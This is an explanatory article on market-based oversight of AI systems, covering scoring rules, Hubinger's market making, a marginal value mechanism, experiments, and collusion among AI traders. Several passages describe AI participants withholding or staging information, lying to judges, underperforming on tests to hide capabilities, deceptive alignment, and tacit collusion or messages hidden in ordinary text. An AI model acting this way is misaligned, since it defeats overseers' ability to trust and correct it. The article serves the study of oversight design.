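# Whether market-based oversight of AI survives colluding or better-informed participants

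## How a market can be used to check what an AI system says

Market-based oversight is a family of proposals for getting true answers from AI systems that know more than the people questioning them. The overseer (the person or institution that wants the answers) sets up an oversight market instead of grading each answer. In this market, AI systems bet, trade or earn money for changing an estimate, under rules meant to let the truthful ones profit. The participants are the AI systems that trade in the market, or their owners. The methods come from economics and statistics, where people have used scoring rules and betting markets for decades to collect forecasts of weather, sales and elections.

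### The oversight problem

Developers usually train and check AI systems by having a person or another model read two answers and mark the better one. This works as long as the reader can tell which is better. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system that outperforms its supervisors at a task. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that such oversight must be reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether a large change to its software opens a security hole. Its engineers could redo the analysis, but the company asked the system in order to save them that work, and if the system is much better at the analysis than they are, redoing it may not settle the question. Several protocols exist for this situation, including markets. As of October 2026, *Comprehension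 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using one of them in production.

Giving people more time to check does not reliably help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban, along with answers written by gpt-4-0613, an OpenAI model from 2023. After researching the answers online, the freelancers were more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The model is old and the protocols were simple, so the result is weak evidence about better protocols, as the researchers say. But the weakness was in the human evaluators, who have not changed since 2023. Stronger systems may make the problem worse, because optimisation against human review leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely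 to catch (*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, 2026).

Economists call this situation information asymmetry. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, compare the overseer of a stronger model to the buyer in a "market for lemons", whose offer can't reflect what only the seller knows. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, start from a designer who doesn't know what an AI system wants, what it can do or what it has found out. In their model, a system can hide capabilities by underperforming on a test, but it can't fake capabilities it lacks. They think incentives may still help, and compare the designer to an auctioneer, who raises revenue without a satisfactory account of how bidders' brains produce choices.

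### Prediction markets and scoring rules

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts whose payoff depends on an event. A contract usually pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract on whether doctors will confirm avian flu in the United States before a set date. Some exchanges only match buyers with sellers. Others have a market maker, a party or formula that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. Prediction markets have a good record with human traders. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which cover US presidential elections, beat major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons.

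The price of such a contract can serve as a probability because trading moves it toward the traders' beliefs. A trader who gives the event probability π, and who cares only about expected money, expects a profit of π − p from buying a contract at price p, and so buys while the price is below π and sells while it is above. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so it settles somewhere among the traders' beliefs. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gives conditions under which the price equals their mean belief, and shows that in a broad class of models it is usually close to the mean.

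Traders also learn from the price. Someone who sees it jump can infer that another trader had a reason to buy, revise their own estimate, and trade again. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether AI systems can do this in 1,772 small markets of three traders each. The traders' private clues together determined the answer. The traders ran on eight mostly small models from early 2026 or before, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The median market priced the correct outcome at 0.91. In the hardest of four puzzles, which required several layers of reasoning about what the other traders knew, the median fell to an uninformative 0.5. The stronger GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as badly on that puzzle in April 2026.

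A proper scoring rule does a similar job for a single forecaster. It is a payment formula under which reporting one's real probability gives the highest expected payment, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Some sensible-looking formulas fail. Suppose the overseer pays the forecaster in proportion to the probability r given to whatever happens. Someone who believes 0.8 then expects 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r), which keeps rising until r = 1, so the rule rewards false certainty. The logarithmic rule pays a + b ln r instead, where a and b are constants. A forecaster with belief π now expects

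$$a + b\,[\pi \ln r + (1-\pi)\ln(1-r)].$$

The slope of this expression in r is b[π/r − (1 − π)/(1 − r)], which is positive below r = π, zero at r = π and negative above it, so the forecaster does best by honestly reporting π. This holds if the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a sure payment and a gamble with the same average equally, and gains nothing from the report except the payment.

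### The logarithmic market scoring rule

A scoring rule gets an estimate from one person, while an ordinary market needs several people who want to trade on the same thing at once. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) combines the two. Anyone may replace the current report, and whoever does receives the new report's score and pays the old report's score. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) points out that this works as a market maker when there are many traders and as a plain scoring rule when there are few. That is convenient for an overseer who may have only two or three participants.

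The logarithmic version, or LMSR, can run as a market in shares. For each of n possible outcomes there is a share that pays one unit of money if that outcome occurs. Write q_i for the number of shares of outcome i that traders hold altogether. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, set out the two formulas that define the market. A cost function keeps track of the money traders have put in:

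$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{q_i/b}$$

and the price of outcome i is

$$p_i(q) = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_j/b}}.$$

The prices always add up to one. A trader whose purchases change the totals from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q).

Taking the logarithm of the price formula gives b ln p_i(q) = q_i − C(q), and this identity turns the share market back into a scoring rule. If outcome i occurs, the trader holds q′_i − q_i winning shares and has paid C(q′) − C(q) for the whole trade, so the profit is

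$$(q'_i - q_i) - [C(q') - C(q)] = b\,[\ln p_i^{\text{new}} - \ln p_i^{\text{old}}].$$

The trader cannot influence the old price, so it can change its payment only through the logarithmic score of the new price. A risk-neutral trader that is myopic, meaning it cares only about the payment for the current step, therefore does best by moving the price to its own belief.

Suppose a series of traders moves the price of the outcome that turns out to be true from p₀ to p₁, then to p₂, and so on up to p_T. The overseer pays them b(ln p₁ − ln p₀), b(ln p₂ − ln p₁), and so on. The intermediate prices cancel in the sum, leaving b(ln p_T − ln p₀), so the total payment depends only on the opening and closing prices, regardless of how many traders took part or how the price moved in between. The closing price cannot exceed 1, and if all n outcomes start at the same price, p₀ is 1/n, so the total cannot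 exceed b ln n. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that the worst-case loss of such market makers stays bounded even against perfectly informed traders.

Take b = 100 and a yes/no question that opens at 0.5. A participant believes the answer is yes with probability 0.8. To bring the price to 0.8 it must buy 100 ln 4 = 138.6 yes shares, for which the cost function charges 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2 = 91.6, an average of 0.66 a share. If the answer is yes, the shares pay 138.6 and the participant gains 47.0, which is 100 ln(0.8/0.5). If the answer is no, it loses the 91.6. By its own belief it expects 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 = 19.3. Moving the price less far, or further, has a lower expected profit:

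| Price after the trade | Profit if yes | Profit if no | Expected profit at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33.6 | −51.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.8 | 47.0 | −91.6 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.8 | −160.9 | 14.8 |

If a second participant then moves the price from 0.8 to 0.95 and the answer is yes, it earns 17.2. The overseer pays the two of them 64.2 in total, the same as a single trader would have earned by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.95. If the second participant thinks the first was wrong and moves the price back to 0.5, its profit or loss cancels out the first one's and the overseer pays nothing on balance. The most the overseer can lose is 100 ln 2 = 69.3, which happens when the final price gives the right answer a probability of 1. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) show in *LOPMM* that the overseer's average cost, weighted by the closing prices, is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence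 between closing and opening prices, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a move from 0.5 to 0.8 this is again 19.3, because the trader's expected profit is the overseer's expected cost.

The liquidity parameter b scales both the trader's expected profit and the overseer's possible loss. At b = 1,000, the same correction has an expected profit of 193, and the overseer could lose up to 693. At b = 10, the expected profit is 1.9, which may not be enough to justify the effort of finding anything out. A larger b also means that any trader, honest or dishonest, must spend more to move the price. Chen and Pennock call choosing b "more art than science". The subsidy is the money that the overseer puts in and expects to lose in return for information. Without it, rational traders would have little reason to bet with one another.

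An overseer with many linked questions can put them into one market. Twenty yes/no questions have 2²⁰ joint outcomes, more than a million, but the maximum loss at b = 100 is 100 ln 2²⁰ = 100 × 20 ln 2 ≈ 1,386, the same as for twenty separate markets. However, Chen and colleagues proved that calculating exact LMSR prices over such combinations is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems like Boolean satisfiability, even when traders may place only very simple bets.

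### What the participants bet on

Some oversight markets have participants bet on facts that the overseer will later observe, such as whether a program passes a hidden test or whether an experiment replicates. The overseer then resolves the market, or decides which bets win, by checking what happened. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran markets of this kind with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They used an LMSR with b = 100 and two outcomes, as in the example above, and chose questions whose answers they already knew.

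A market is the design to use when the truth will eventually be known. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, judges bets and proper scoring rules superior to the alternatives whenever the overseer can observe the truth. The overseer doesn't have to check every report, because a proper scoring rule stays proper if each report has some fixed chance of being scored. Lehmann also lists cases where the check never comes, or comes too late to matter: the effects of a policy nobody adopted, forecasts for the distant future, and a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to collect on a bet. Many of the questions an overseer would want to ask a very capable system fall into one of these categories.

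When a fact can't be checked directly, participants can instead bet on what a judge will conclude. The judge is a person or model whose verdict settles the bet. Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, AI safety via market making, works this way. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) implements a simple version. One model states a claim, its reasons and a probability. A second copy of the same model writes whatever argument it expects to shift that probability the most. The first model then gives a new judgment, and the exchange stops after ten judgments or once the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another. In late 2025 the team ran this on GPT-4.1 and other OpenAI models, on Qwen3 and on Llama 3. For the Qwen3 models, final answers were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than first answers. For GPT-4.1, the change ranged from a loss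 of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.5, depending on the test. The researchers assumed both sides acted in good faith and left deceptive traders for later work.

That experiment used known answers to grade the result. An overseer who needs a judge has no such answers, so the settled probability estimates the judge's verdict. It estimates the truth only to the extent that the judge's verdicts are accurate.

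The remaining design pays participants according to how much their information improves a decision the overseer has to make, which may be something other than naming a probability. The timing of payment matters a great deal, as an example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh shows. An overseer gives an event probability 0.1. A participant knows two facts: the first alone would raise the estimate to 0.4, while both together would raise it only to 0.2. Suppose the overseer pays at once for the apparent improvement in its forecast, measured by the logarithmic score. Reporting the first fact alone then earns 0.31, while reporting both earns only 0.04, so the participant withholds the second.

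Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore postpone the payment. Further copies of the AI system may add information until none expects to gain by doing so. The overseer then values each contribution using everything it has heard. In the example, a second copy that supplies the missing fact earns 0.09, and the first copy's payment for its half-truth drops to −0.05. The two payments add up to the 0.04 that the overseer gained, just as successive payments do in the LMSR. When the overseer only has to decide what probability to assign to a yes/no question, this mechanism is a form of Hubinger's market making.

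### Better-informed participants and collusion

An informed trader is a participant who knows something about the answer that the price does not yet reflect. Every oversight market needs such traders, because without them the price stays at the overseer's opening guess. Market scoring rules are designed for them and raise the price whenever someone buys, because a purchase suggests the price was too low. But a participant who knows more than the market maker or the judge can choose how much of its knowledge to show, and when. It may trade only part of the way towards its belief. It may also push the price the wrong way first, then profit from correcting those who followed, which Chen and Pennock call bluffing. Before a judge, it may win with an argument whose flaw the judge cannot find. In such cases, the bound of b ln n still limits how much money the overseer can lose, but it does not make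 the estimate more accurate.

Collusion, the other threat, means participants acting for their joint gain and against the purpose of the scheme, with or without an agreement. An oversight market normally relies on rivalry. If one trader leaves the price wrong, another can earn money by correcting it. Traders who care about their combined profit may leave it wrong on purpose. This worry is more pressing with AI systems than with people because the participants may be copies of one model that arrive at the same strategy without communicating. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh raise it about their own mechanism, where the total reward is not fixed, so any set number of copies might cooperate to increase it. Lehmann raises it about schemes that pay respondents according to how their reports compare with one another's, which some overseers use when they have no true answer to score reports against.

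Copies of a model can also make the same mistakes without pursuing any gain. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.70 between the errors of their honest Llama 3.1 8B traders. N traders with error correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten of these traders were equivalent to about 1.4. An overseer who sees ten participants agree on a wrong price cannot tell from the price alone whether they colluded or made the same mistake.

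## The case that trading rewards truthful AI systems

The argument for oversight markets is that participants can profit by exposing one another's errors. If one AI system makes a false claim that misleads the overseer, another that knows why the claim is wrong earns money by explaining the error, and the overseer does not need to know in advance which system to believe. Two proposals apply this idea to questions that a judge has to settle. Evan Hubinger's market making, from 2020, pays a model for arguments that move a prediction of the judge's final opinion. The marginal value mechanism, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh published in April 2026, pays for each piece of information according to how much it improved a decision.

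### Hubinger's market making

In *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), a developer trains two models with the help of a human judge. The first model, M, is the market maker. It quotes a probability that the judge will end up answering yes to some question. The second, Adv (short for adversary), is the trader, and writes arguments that move M's probability. Training on one question goes like this:

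1. M reads the question and quotes a probability p₀.
2. Adv, which can also query M, writes the argument it expects to move M's prediction furthest, in either direction.
3. M reads the question together with the argument and quotes a new probability, p₁.
4. Adv adds another argument and M predicts again. They continue until the predictions stop changing or a set number of rounds has passed.
5. The judge reads the question and all the arguments, and gives a final probability p*.

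The developer then scores both models on every round. A model's loss is the quantity that training drives down, and for round t the two losses can be written as

$$L_{M,t} = -p^*\ln p_t - (1-p^*)\ln(1-p_t)$$

$$L_{Adv,t} = -\,|p_{t+1}-p_t|.$$

M's loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed and the judge's final probability in place of a yes/no outcome. M does best by predicting the average of the final probabilities it considers possible. Adv's loss is lower the further its argument moves M's prediction. Suppose M predicts 0.5 at first, 0.8 after one argument and 0.9 after a second, and the judge settles on 0.9. M's losses for the three predictions are 0.69, 0.36 and 0.33, and Adv's losses for the two arguments are −0.3 and −0.1. The last round has no later prediction to compare with, so the developer can use the judge's answer instead or run M once more.

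After training, the developer discards Adv and uses M to answer questions. M can go beyond yes or no and give a probability to every answer the judge might write. This suits a language model, which already assigns probabilities to strings of text.

The market analogy explains why Hubinger expects the final prediction to be useful. Suppose a trader with one dollar can influence the event it is betting on. The market prices yes at p, and some action would change the probability of yes to p′. If p′ is above p, the dollar buys 1/p yes shares, for an expected profit of (p′ − p)/p. If p′ is below p, it buys 1/(1 − p) no shares, for an expected profit of (p − p′)/(1 − p). In either direction, a bigger change earns more. At a price of 0.6, for example, raising the probability to 0.9 earns an expected $0.50, and lowering it to 0.3 earns $0.75.

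A stable price in such a market suggests that no available action would move the probability much, because a trader could have profited by taking any action that would. If the actions are arguments and the event is the judge's final opinion, the stable price is an estimate of what the judge would think after hearing every argument that could change their mind. Hubinger calls this "a sort of reflective equilibrium".

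A misleading argument may persuade the judge at first, but if a convincing rebuttal exists, Adv is rewarded for producing it. M has to predict what the judge will think after hearing both, so it learns to discount the misleading argument as soon as it appears. The argument then no longer shifts M's prediction, and Adv gets no reward for making it. This assumes that the rebuttal persuades the judge more than the falsehood did, and Hubinger accepts that for some questions it might not.

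The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) treats market making as a variant of debate, an earlier proposal in which two models argue for different answers and a human picks the winner. Hubinger saw one advantage over debate, which is that Adv may raise any position that would sway the judge, while a debate tests only the two positions the debaters chose. He expected the resulting opinion to be somewhat better, but said he did not believe this very strongly.

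### Myopia and cross-examination

The scheme needs Adv, the trader, to be myopic, meaning that it cares only about the current round. A myopic trader should immediately reveal everything that pushes the prediction its way, whereas one that plans ahead can earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. M should be myopic too, because a prediction can influence the thing it predicts, and a non-myopic M might choose self-fulfilling predictions.

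Hubinger regards this requirement as an advantage. His main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that its developers will deploy it, and then pursues other aims. A model has a reason to do this only if its goals extend beyond the current training episode. Debaters have to plan several moves ahead to win, so a developer who inspects one would have to work out whether its planning continues past the end of the debate. In market making, neither model needs to plan beyond the current round, so the developer can treat any multi-step planning as a warning sign. Detecting such planning should be easier than measuring how far it extends.

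That argument about which check is easier is plausible, but it doesn't supply the check. Hubinger proposes that the judge inspect M for signs of planning, using M's own answers as an aid, and that the developer add the result to M's loss. M would need training on questions about oversight for this to help. The same inspection would cover Adv. He called it "still pretty unknown" whether such a combination of oversight and transparency tools would produce the kind of myopia he wanted.

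Cross-examination deals with lies by Adv. Each argument comes with a copy of Adv saved when it wrote the argument. In a later round, the current Adv can question the saved copy, look for contradictions, or inspect its internal workings for evidence that it knew the claim was false. The current Adv can then report any lie it finds to the judge.

Exposing a lie does not directly penalize Adv for telling it. Suppose a lie moves M's prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 and the exposure moves it down to 0.4. Adv earns 0.4 for lying and then 0.5 for exposing its own lie. A myopic Adv considers only the immediate reward for each argument, so the second argument undoing the first does not discourage the lie. Over many questions, M can learn that the judge ends up ignoring lies of this kind and stop changing its prediction in response to them. Only then does Adv stop earning reward for lying, and M can learn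 this only if Adv's lies usually get caught.

### What a limited judge can check

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked the proposal's simplicity but argued in the comments on it that market making would be weaker than debate. He compared the two using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them, and placed market making at NP and debate at PSPACE. NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, however hard they are to find, such as sudoku. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP. One PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win in certain board games, where a full proof needs an answer to every possible sequence of replies.

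His example was a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one side states the total and the sum of each half, and the judge checks that the halves add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debaters then split that half in the same way, and after ten splits they reach a single number, which the judge can read. The judge has followed only one path through a large tree of claims, but can trust the branches it never visited because the opponent chose not to attack them.

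In market making, Adv could also state the sum of each half. But Adv is rewarded only for moving the prediction, so the judge has no reason to believe it, and there is no opponent whose failure to object would support the claim. The judge can rely only on what the arguments themselves establish, which for this list means going through about a thousand additions. Shah concluded that market making would give worse answers than debate if the transcripts were the same length. With much longer transcripts it might do as well, but training would take more resources.

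Hubinger replied that Adv can cite M. Suppose the judge has to sum a list of numbers and accepts only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, Adv may point out that the sum is that number. For a longer list, Adv may report M's predictions for the two halves and add them together. If M predicts that the judge will settle on 18 for the list 3, 5, 2, 7, but predicts 8 and 9 for its halves, Adv can report those two predictions. The judge then checks that 8 + 9 = 17, and M's prediction moves. Adv can move M's prediction this way unless M predicted 17 in the first place.

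The proof is by induction. M must be right about single numbers, because the judge can read them. Suppose M is right about all lists of fewer than n numbers. Then for a list of n numbers, the only argument the judge accepts leads to the correct sum, so M must predict that sum. A fully trained M gives the right sum immediately, and the judge has to check only one addition, however long the list is.

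*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extends the idea from sums to computation in general. The judge asks for the state of a computer after step i, Adv cites M's answer for step i − 1, and the judge checks the single step between them. A computation may take an exponential number of steps, but the number i is short enough to write down, just as a trillion has only thirteen digits. Market making therefore reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE. If Adv and M can also use pointers, which are references to texts too long for the judge to read in full, the scheme reaches R, the class of yes/no problems that some program is guaranteed to solve eventually.

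Other schemes have results at least as strong as these for market making. Debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, which contains EXP. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), shows that several rival schemes, in which a person answers questions with the help of models trained on that person's judgements, also reach EXP. All these classes are lower bounds, so a better proof could raise any of them.

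The proofs also make strong assumptions, namely that the judge can follow any efficient procedure without mistakes and query the models at will, and that the models have reached the lowest possible loss. A commenter objected that no physical machine could behave optimally on problems this hard, so a safety argument that relies on optimal behaviour would not cover any system people build. The reply was that it is still useful to know where a training method leads in the limit. Debate's ability to solve problems beyond NP depends on the same idealisation. Hubinger notes that without optimal play, debate too is limited to what the judge can verify.

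### Circular arguments and the missing reward

Shah had a more practical objection to letting Adv cite M. Early in training, many of M's answers are wrong, but the judge would treat them as correct, so errors could support each other. For example, Adv might defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing M's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing M's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Each step of algebra is valid, but both claims are false. A judge who can check the algebra but not the underlying sums would not notice.

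The list of numbers avoids this because every claim rests on claims about shorter lists, down to single numbers. Hubinger thought a judge could in theory arrange any computable question this way, but Shah doubted that people could do so in practice. Another commenter suggested that M would learn the simple cases first and that accuracy would then spread to the harder ones, since a judge who understands the system will trust M more on simple cases. The commenter conceded that this is much less natural for questions with no obvious simpler cases. The previous section's example, whether a software change opens a security hole, may be such a question, because even if parts of the analysis break down into smaller checks, nobody can check that way that nothing has been overlooked.

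Debate has some protection against circular arguments because it displays a whole path of supporting claims, so the losing side can show the judge a short circle. Shah also allowed that circles may not matter much, since there are usually many ways to argue for a true answer and it would be a strange coincidence if all of them failed in the same direction. He said he would want to see experiments.

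His other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a very large number of coins are flipped and the judge must estimate how many came up heads. M and Adv can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time, and estimates the total as the heads seen so far plus half of the coins not yet seen. Hubinger hopes that M will predict the final answer from the start, but then no argument changes M's prediction, and Adv earns nothing. If Adv instead reveals one randomly chosen coin per round, each coin changes the judge's estimate by half a head, and M's best prediction changes by nearly as much. Adv then earns about 0.5 in every round, so training rewards it more for keeping M uncertain than for helping M settle on an answer.

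Hubinger answered that this Adv is not myopic in the sense he intended. It considers how its general habits shaped what M learned to predict, whereas a properly myopic Adv treats M as given and looks for the best argument now. Shah asked how anyone would train such a model. Hubinger said that suitable reinforcement learning would at least not discourage this kind of myopia, but that guaranteeing it would require the extra inspection described above. His complexity proofs need the same assumption. They require Adv to keep giving the correct argument when it no longer earns anything for doing so.

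Shah pointed out that debate does not have this problem because it is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and training a model against itself should converge in such games. His argument seems stronger on this point, because Hubinger's reply describes an Adv that would make the scheme work, but the two losses alone do not produce that Adv.

Questions that take longer to settle than anything in training pose a further difficulty. One commenter asked what M would have said in 1690 if asked whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people were still arguing about centuries later. Hubinger said the answer depended on unknown facts about how neural networks generalise. He guessed that if developers simply scaled up the methods of 2020, the model would try to deceive them. He presented market making as a good goal for training, but left open whether training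 would achieve it.

### Paying for information by its final value

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh start from the decision the overseer has to make. Copies of one AI system, all with the same knowledge, send the overseer messages in turn. After each message the overseer notes which option it would now choose. Write a_n for its choice after the nth message m_n, a_0 for its choice before any message, c_n for the cost of the nth message, and U for how good an option really is. When the last copy, number N, has finished, the nth copy receives

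$$R_n = E\left[\,U(a_n) - U(a_{n-1}) \mid m_1,\dots,m_N\right] - c_n.$$

The difference U(a_n) − U(a_{n−1}) is how much the nth message improved the decision. The overseer cannot observe this improvement, so it estimates it at the end from everything the copies have said. This is why the half-truth in the previous section's example received a negative payment. The number of copies is not fixed, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also rely on to discourage collusion.

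The hope is that the first copy will say something that stands up to challenge. The paper formalizes this as inextensible information. A message extends the ones before it if it is worth at least its cost, judged by what the overseer knows right after hearing it. The first message is inextensible if every message that extends it can be extended by another that makes the whole sequence inextensible. Loosely, any objection that looks good can be met with a good answer.

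The theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each copy makes the best move for itself at every point the game could reach, given how later copies will respond. According to the paper, the first copy in such an equilibrium sends an inextensible message with the highest value of any such message, as judged by an overseer who has heard nothing else, and all later copies stay silent. The overseer would get one message that no other copy could profitably correct.

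The printed proof does not establish this. If the first message is extensible, the second copy has a profitable reply, and the proof wrongly treats this as contradicting subgame perfection. A second copy that sends its profitable reply is making its best move, as the equilibrium requires. To rule out extensible first messages, a proof would have to show that the first copy could have done better with another message. The definition also has a smaller flaw. It requires a message to be worth at least its cost, and silence has zero cost and zero value, so silence counts as extending every message and the chain of objections and answers never ends. Requiring a message to be worth strictly more than its cost fixes this.

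The main gap also looks repairable. The paper lets a copy combine several messages into one, at the sum of their costs. If other copies would profitably add to the first message, the first copy could include those additions itself and collect all the payments the others would have received, because the intermediate decisions cancel when the payments are added up. No other copy could then profitably add anything. So a first message that leaves room for profitable replies always earns less than the combined one. When there are finitely many possible messages and no ties between payoffs, applying this argument backwards from the end of the game gives all three parts of the theorem.

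Even if the proof is sound, the result applies only to an idealised overseer that updates perfectly on everything it hears and shares its starting beliefs with the AI system. The model also has no outright lies. It treats a false claim as a true report of what the system said, and the overseer has to work out how much to infer from that. The theorem therefore does not cover a human judge who finds a bad argument convincing. It also assumes that each copy maximises its own payment, so it does not cover copies that care about their total payment.

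### When the truth is too expensive to defend

Ideally, the system would send the message that is best in light of everything it knows. The marginal value mechanism does not always achieve this, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show with a counterexample. The overseer chooses between two options, A and B, and three facts bear on the choice, each of which reverses the picture:

| What the overseer has heard | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
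|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Fact 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Facts 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Facts 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |

Given all the information the system has, B is the better option. Providing fact 1 or 2 takes little away from a copy's reward, while providing fact 3 takes away 100. It would be best to reveal fact 1, which leads the overseer to B. But if the first copy does so, the second can reveal fact 2, and the overseer returns to A. By the overseer's final estimate, the first message was then worth −1 and the second +1. A third copy could bring the overseer back to B by revealing fact 3, but it would gain 1 and lose 100. The first copy can predict this, so it reveals nothing, and the overseer picks A.

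The failure depends on how much the defence costs relative to what is at stake. Suppose the same choice mattered 200 times as much. A third copy would then gain 200 by spending 100, so a second copy that revealed fact 2 would end up with −200. The second copy would therefore stay silent, the first could safely reveal fact 1, and nobody would have to pay for fact 3. The threat of a defence is enough to deter the second copy, provided the defence would be worth its cost.

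Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a general limit of this kind, but have not yet done so. Under it, the overseer's loss could never exceed some measure of how hard it is to defend the right answer. Such a limit would be most useful on important questions where good evidence is easy to produce. It would help little with a technical claim that takes months of work to defend but only one plausible paragraph to cast doubt on. They have built software for a related market, in which a language model helps buyers by inspecting information before they pay for it, but the marginal value mechanism itself is still theoretical.

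### Experiments with cooperative models

Researchers have tried simple versions of Hubinger's loop. Holmes showed in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) that open-weight language models of the time could play both roles, but had not implemented the training steps. In November 2025, Gho and colleagues ran the larger test described in the previous section, which compared the market maker's last answer with its first.

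They used five datasets. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, Scruples contains real dilemmas from online advice forums, CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge, and two parts of the ETHICS collection cover commonsense morality and justice. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS commonsense | ETHICS justice |
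|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (five models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (seven models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (four models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

The −1.0 figure for the GPT models on justice seems to leave out GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of them. Including it, the five individual results average −0.3.

Results varied widely between models. Qwen3 8B gained between 11 and 18 points on every dataset, and Qwen3 14B gained 20 on justice. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, barely changed. Llama 3 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA and lost a little on both ETHICS datasets. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b lost 3.3 points on Scruples and changed by about half a point or less on the other datasets. Gho and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models benefit most. They suggest that the smallest cannot make good use of the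 arguments, and that the largest already answer so many questions correctly that they have less room to improve. This is a little discouraging for oversight, since the scheme is meant for the strongest systems. But the questions were easy for a strong model, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current models on hard questions.

The gains also can't be credited to market incentives. The team prompted the models to play their roles but did not train them on Hubinger's losses, so no reward or penalty depended on either model's answers. Some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the question, which the comparison between first and last answers cannot rule out. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8 points higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting accuracy.

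The test also assumed good faith on both sides, although Gho and colleagues acknowledge that a trader trying to shift the prediction as far as possible may use deceptive arguments. Hubinger's Adv has that goal, and his case for truthfulness depends on its lies being caught.

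## The case that capable AI participants will coordinate, and the case that design can prevent it

Market making and the marginal value mechanism may both fail if the participants would all gain more by keeping quiet about one another's errors. AI safety researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether capable systems would do this. Eric Drexler, an engineer and nanotechnology pioneer, thinks an overseer can arrange AI systems so that conspiracies among them fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks systems much smarter than their overseer would cooperate however they were arranged. Their dispute applies to any group of AI systems that check each other's work, including traders in an oversight market.

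### How keeping quiet can pay

Christiano (2015), in *On heterogeneous objectives*, gives an example in which two AI systems each get a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns 1. If the other system stops the theft, it earns 1 and the thief loses 2. If they meet only once, each does better by stopping the other, so neither should steal.

If the two systems meet every day, both can steal and leave each other alone, each earning 1 a day. A system that breaks this truce by stealing and stopping the other's theft earns 2 that day. If the other then stops every later theft, the system that broke the truce earns nothing more. Suppose each system values tomorrow's payment at a fraction δ of today's. The truce is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 2, so the truce can last whenever δ is at least one half. In an oversight market, the cookie represents what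 participants gain from an uncorrected false answer, and stopping the theft represents correcting it.

The two systems can keep the truce without ever discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. Two shops do this when they keep prices high because each has seen the other match every cut. In explicit collusion, the parties communicate. The two kinds are harder to tell apart in AI systems, which may hide messages in ordinary text or act alike because they share the same training. Copies of one model may even have the same goal from the start, and so have no incentive to break the truce. An overseer who reads every message might catch an explicit agreement, but this wouldn't reveal a tacit one because no messages are exchanged.

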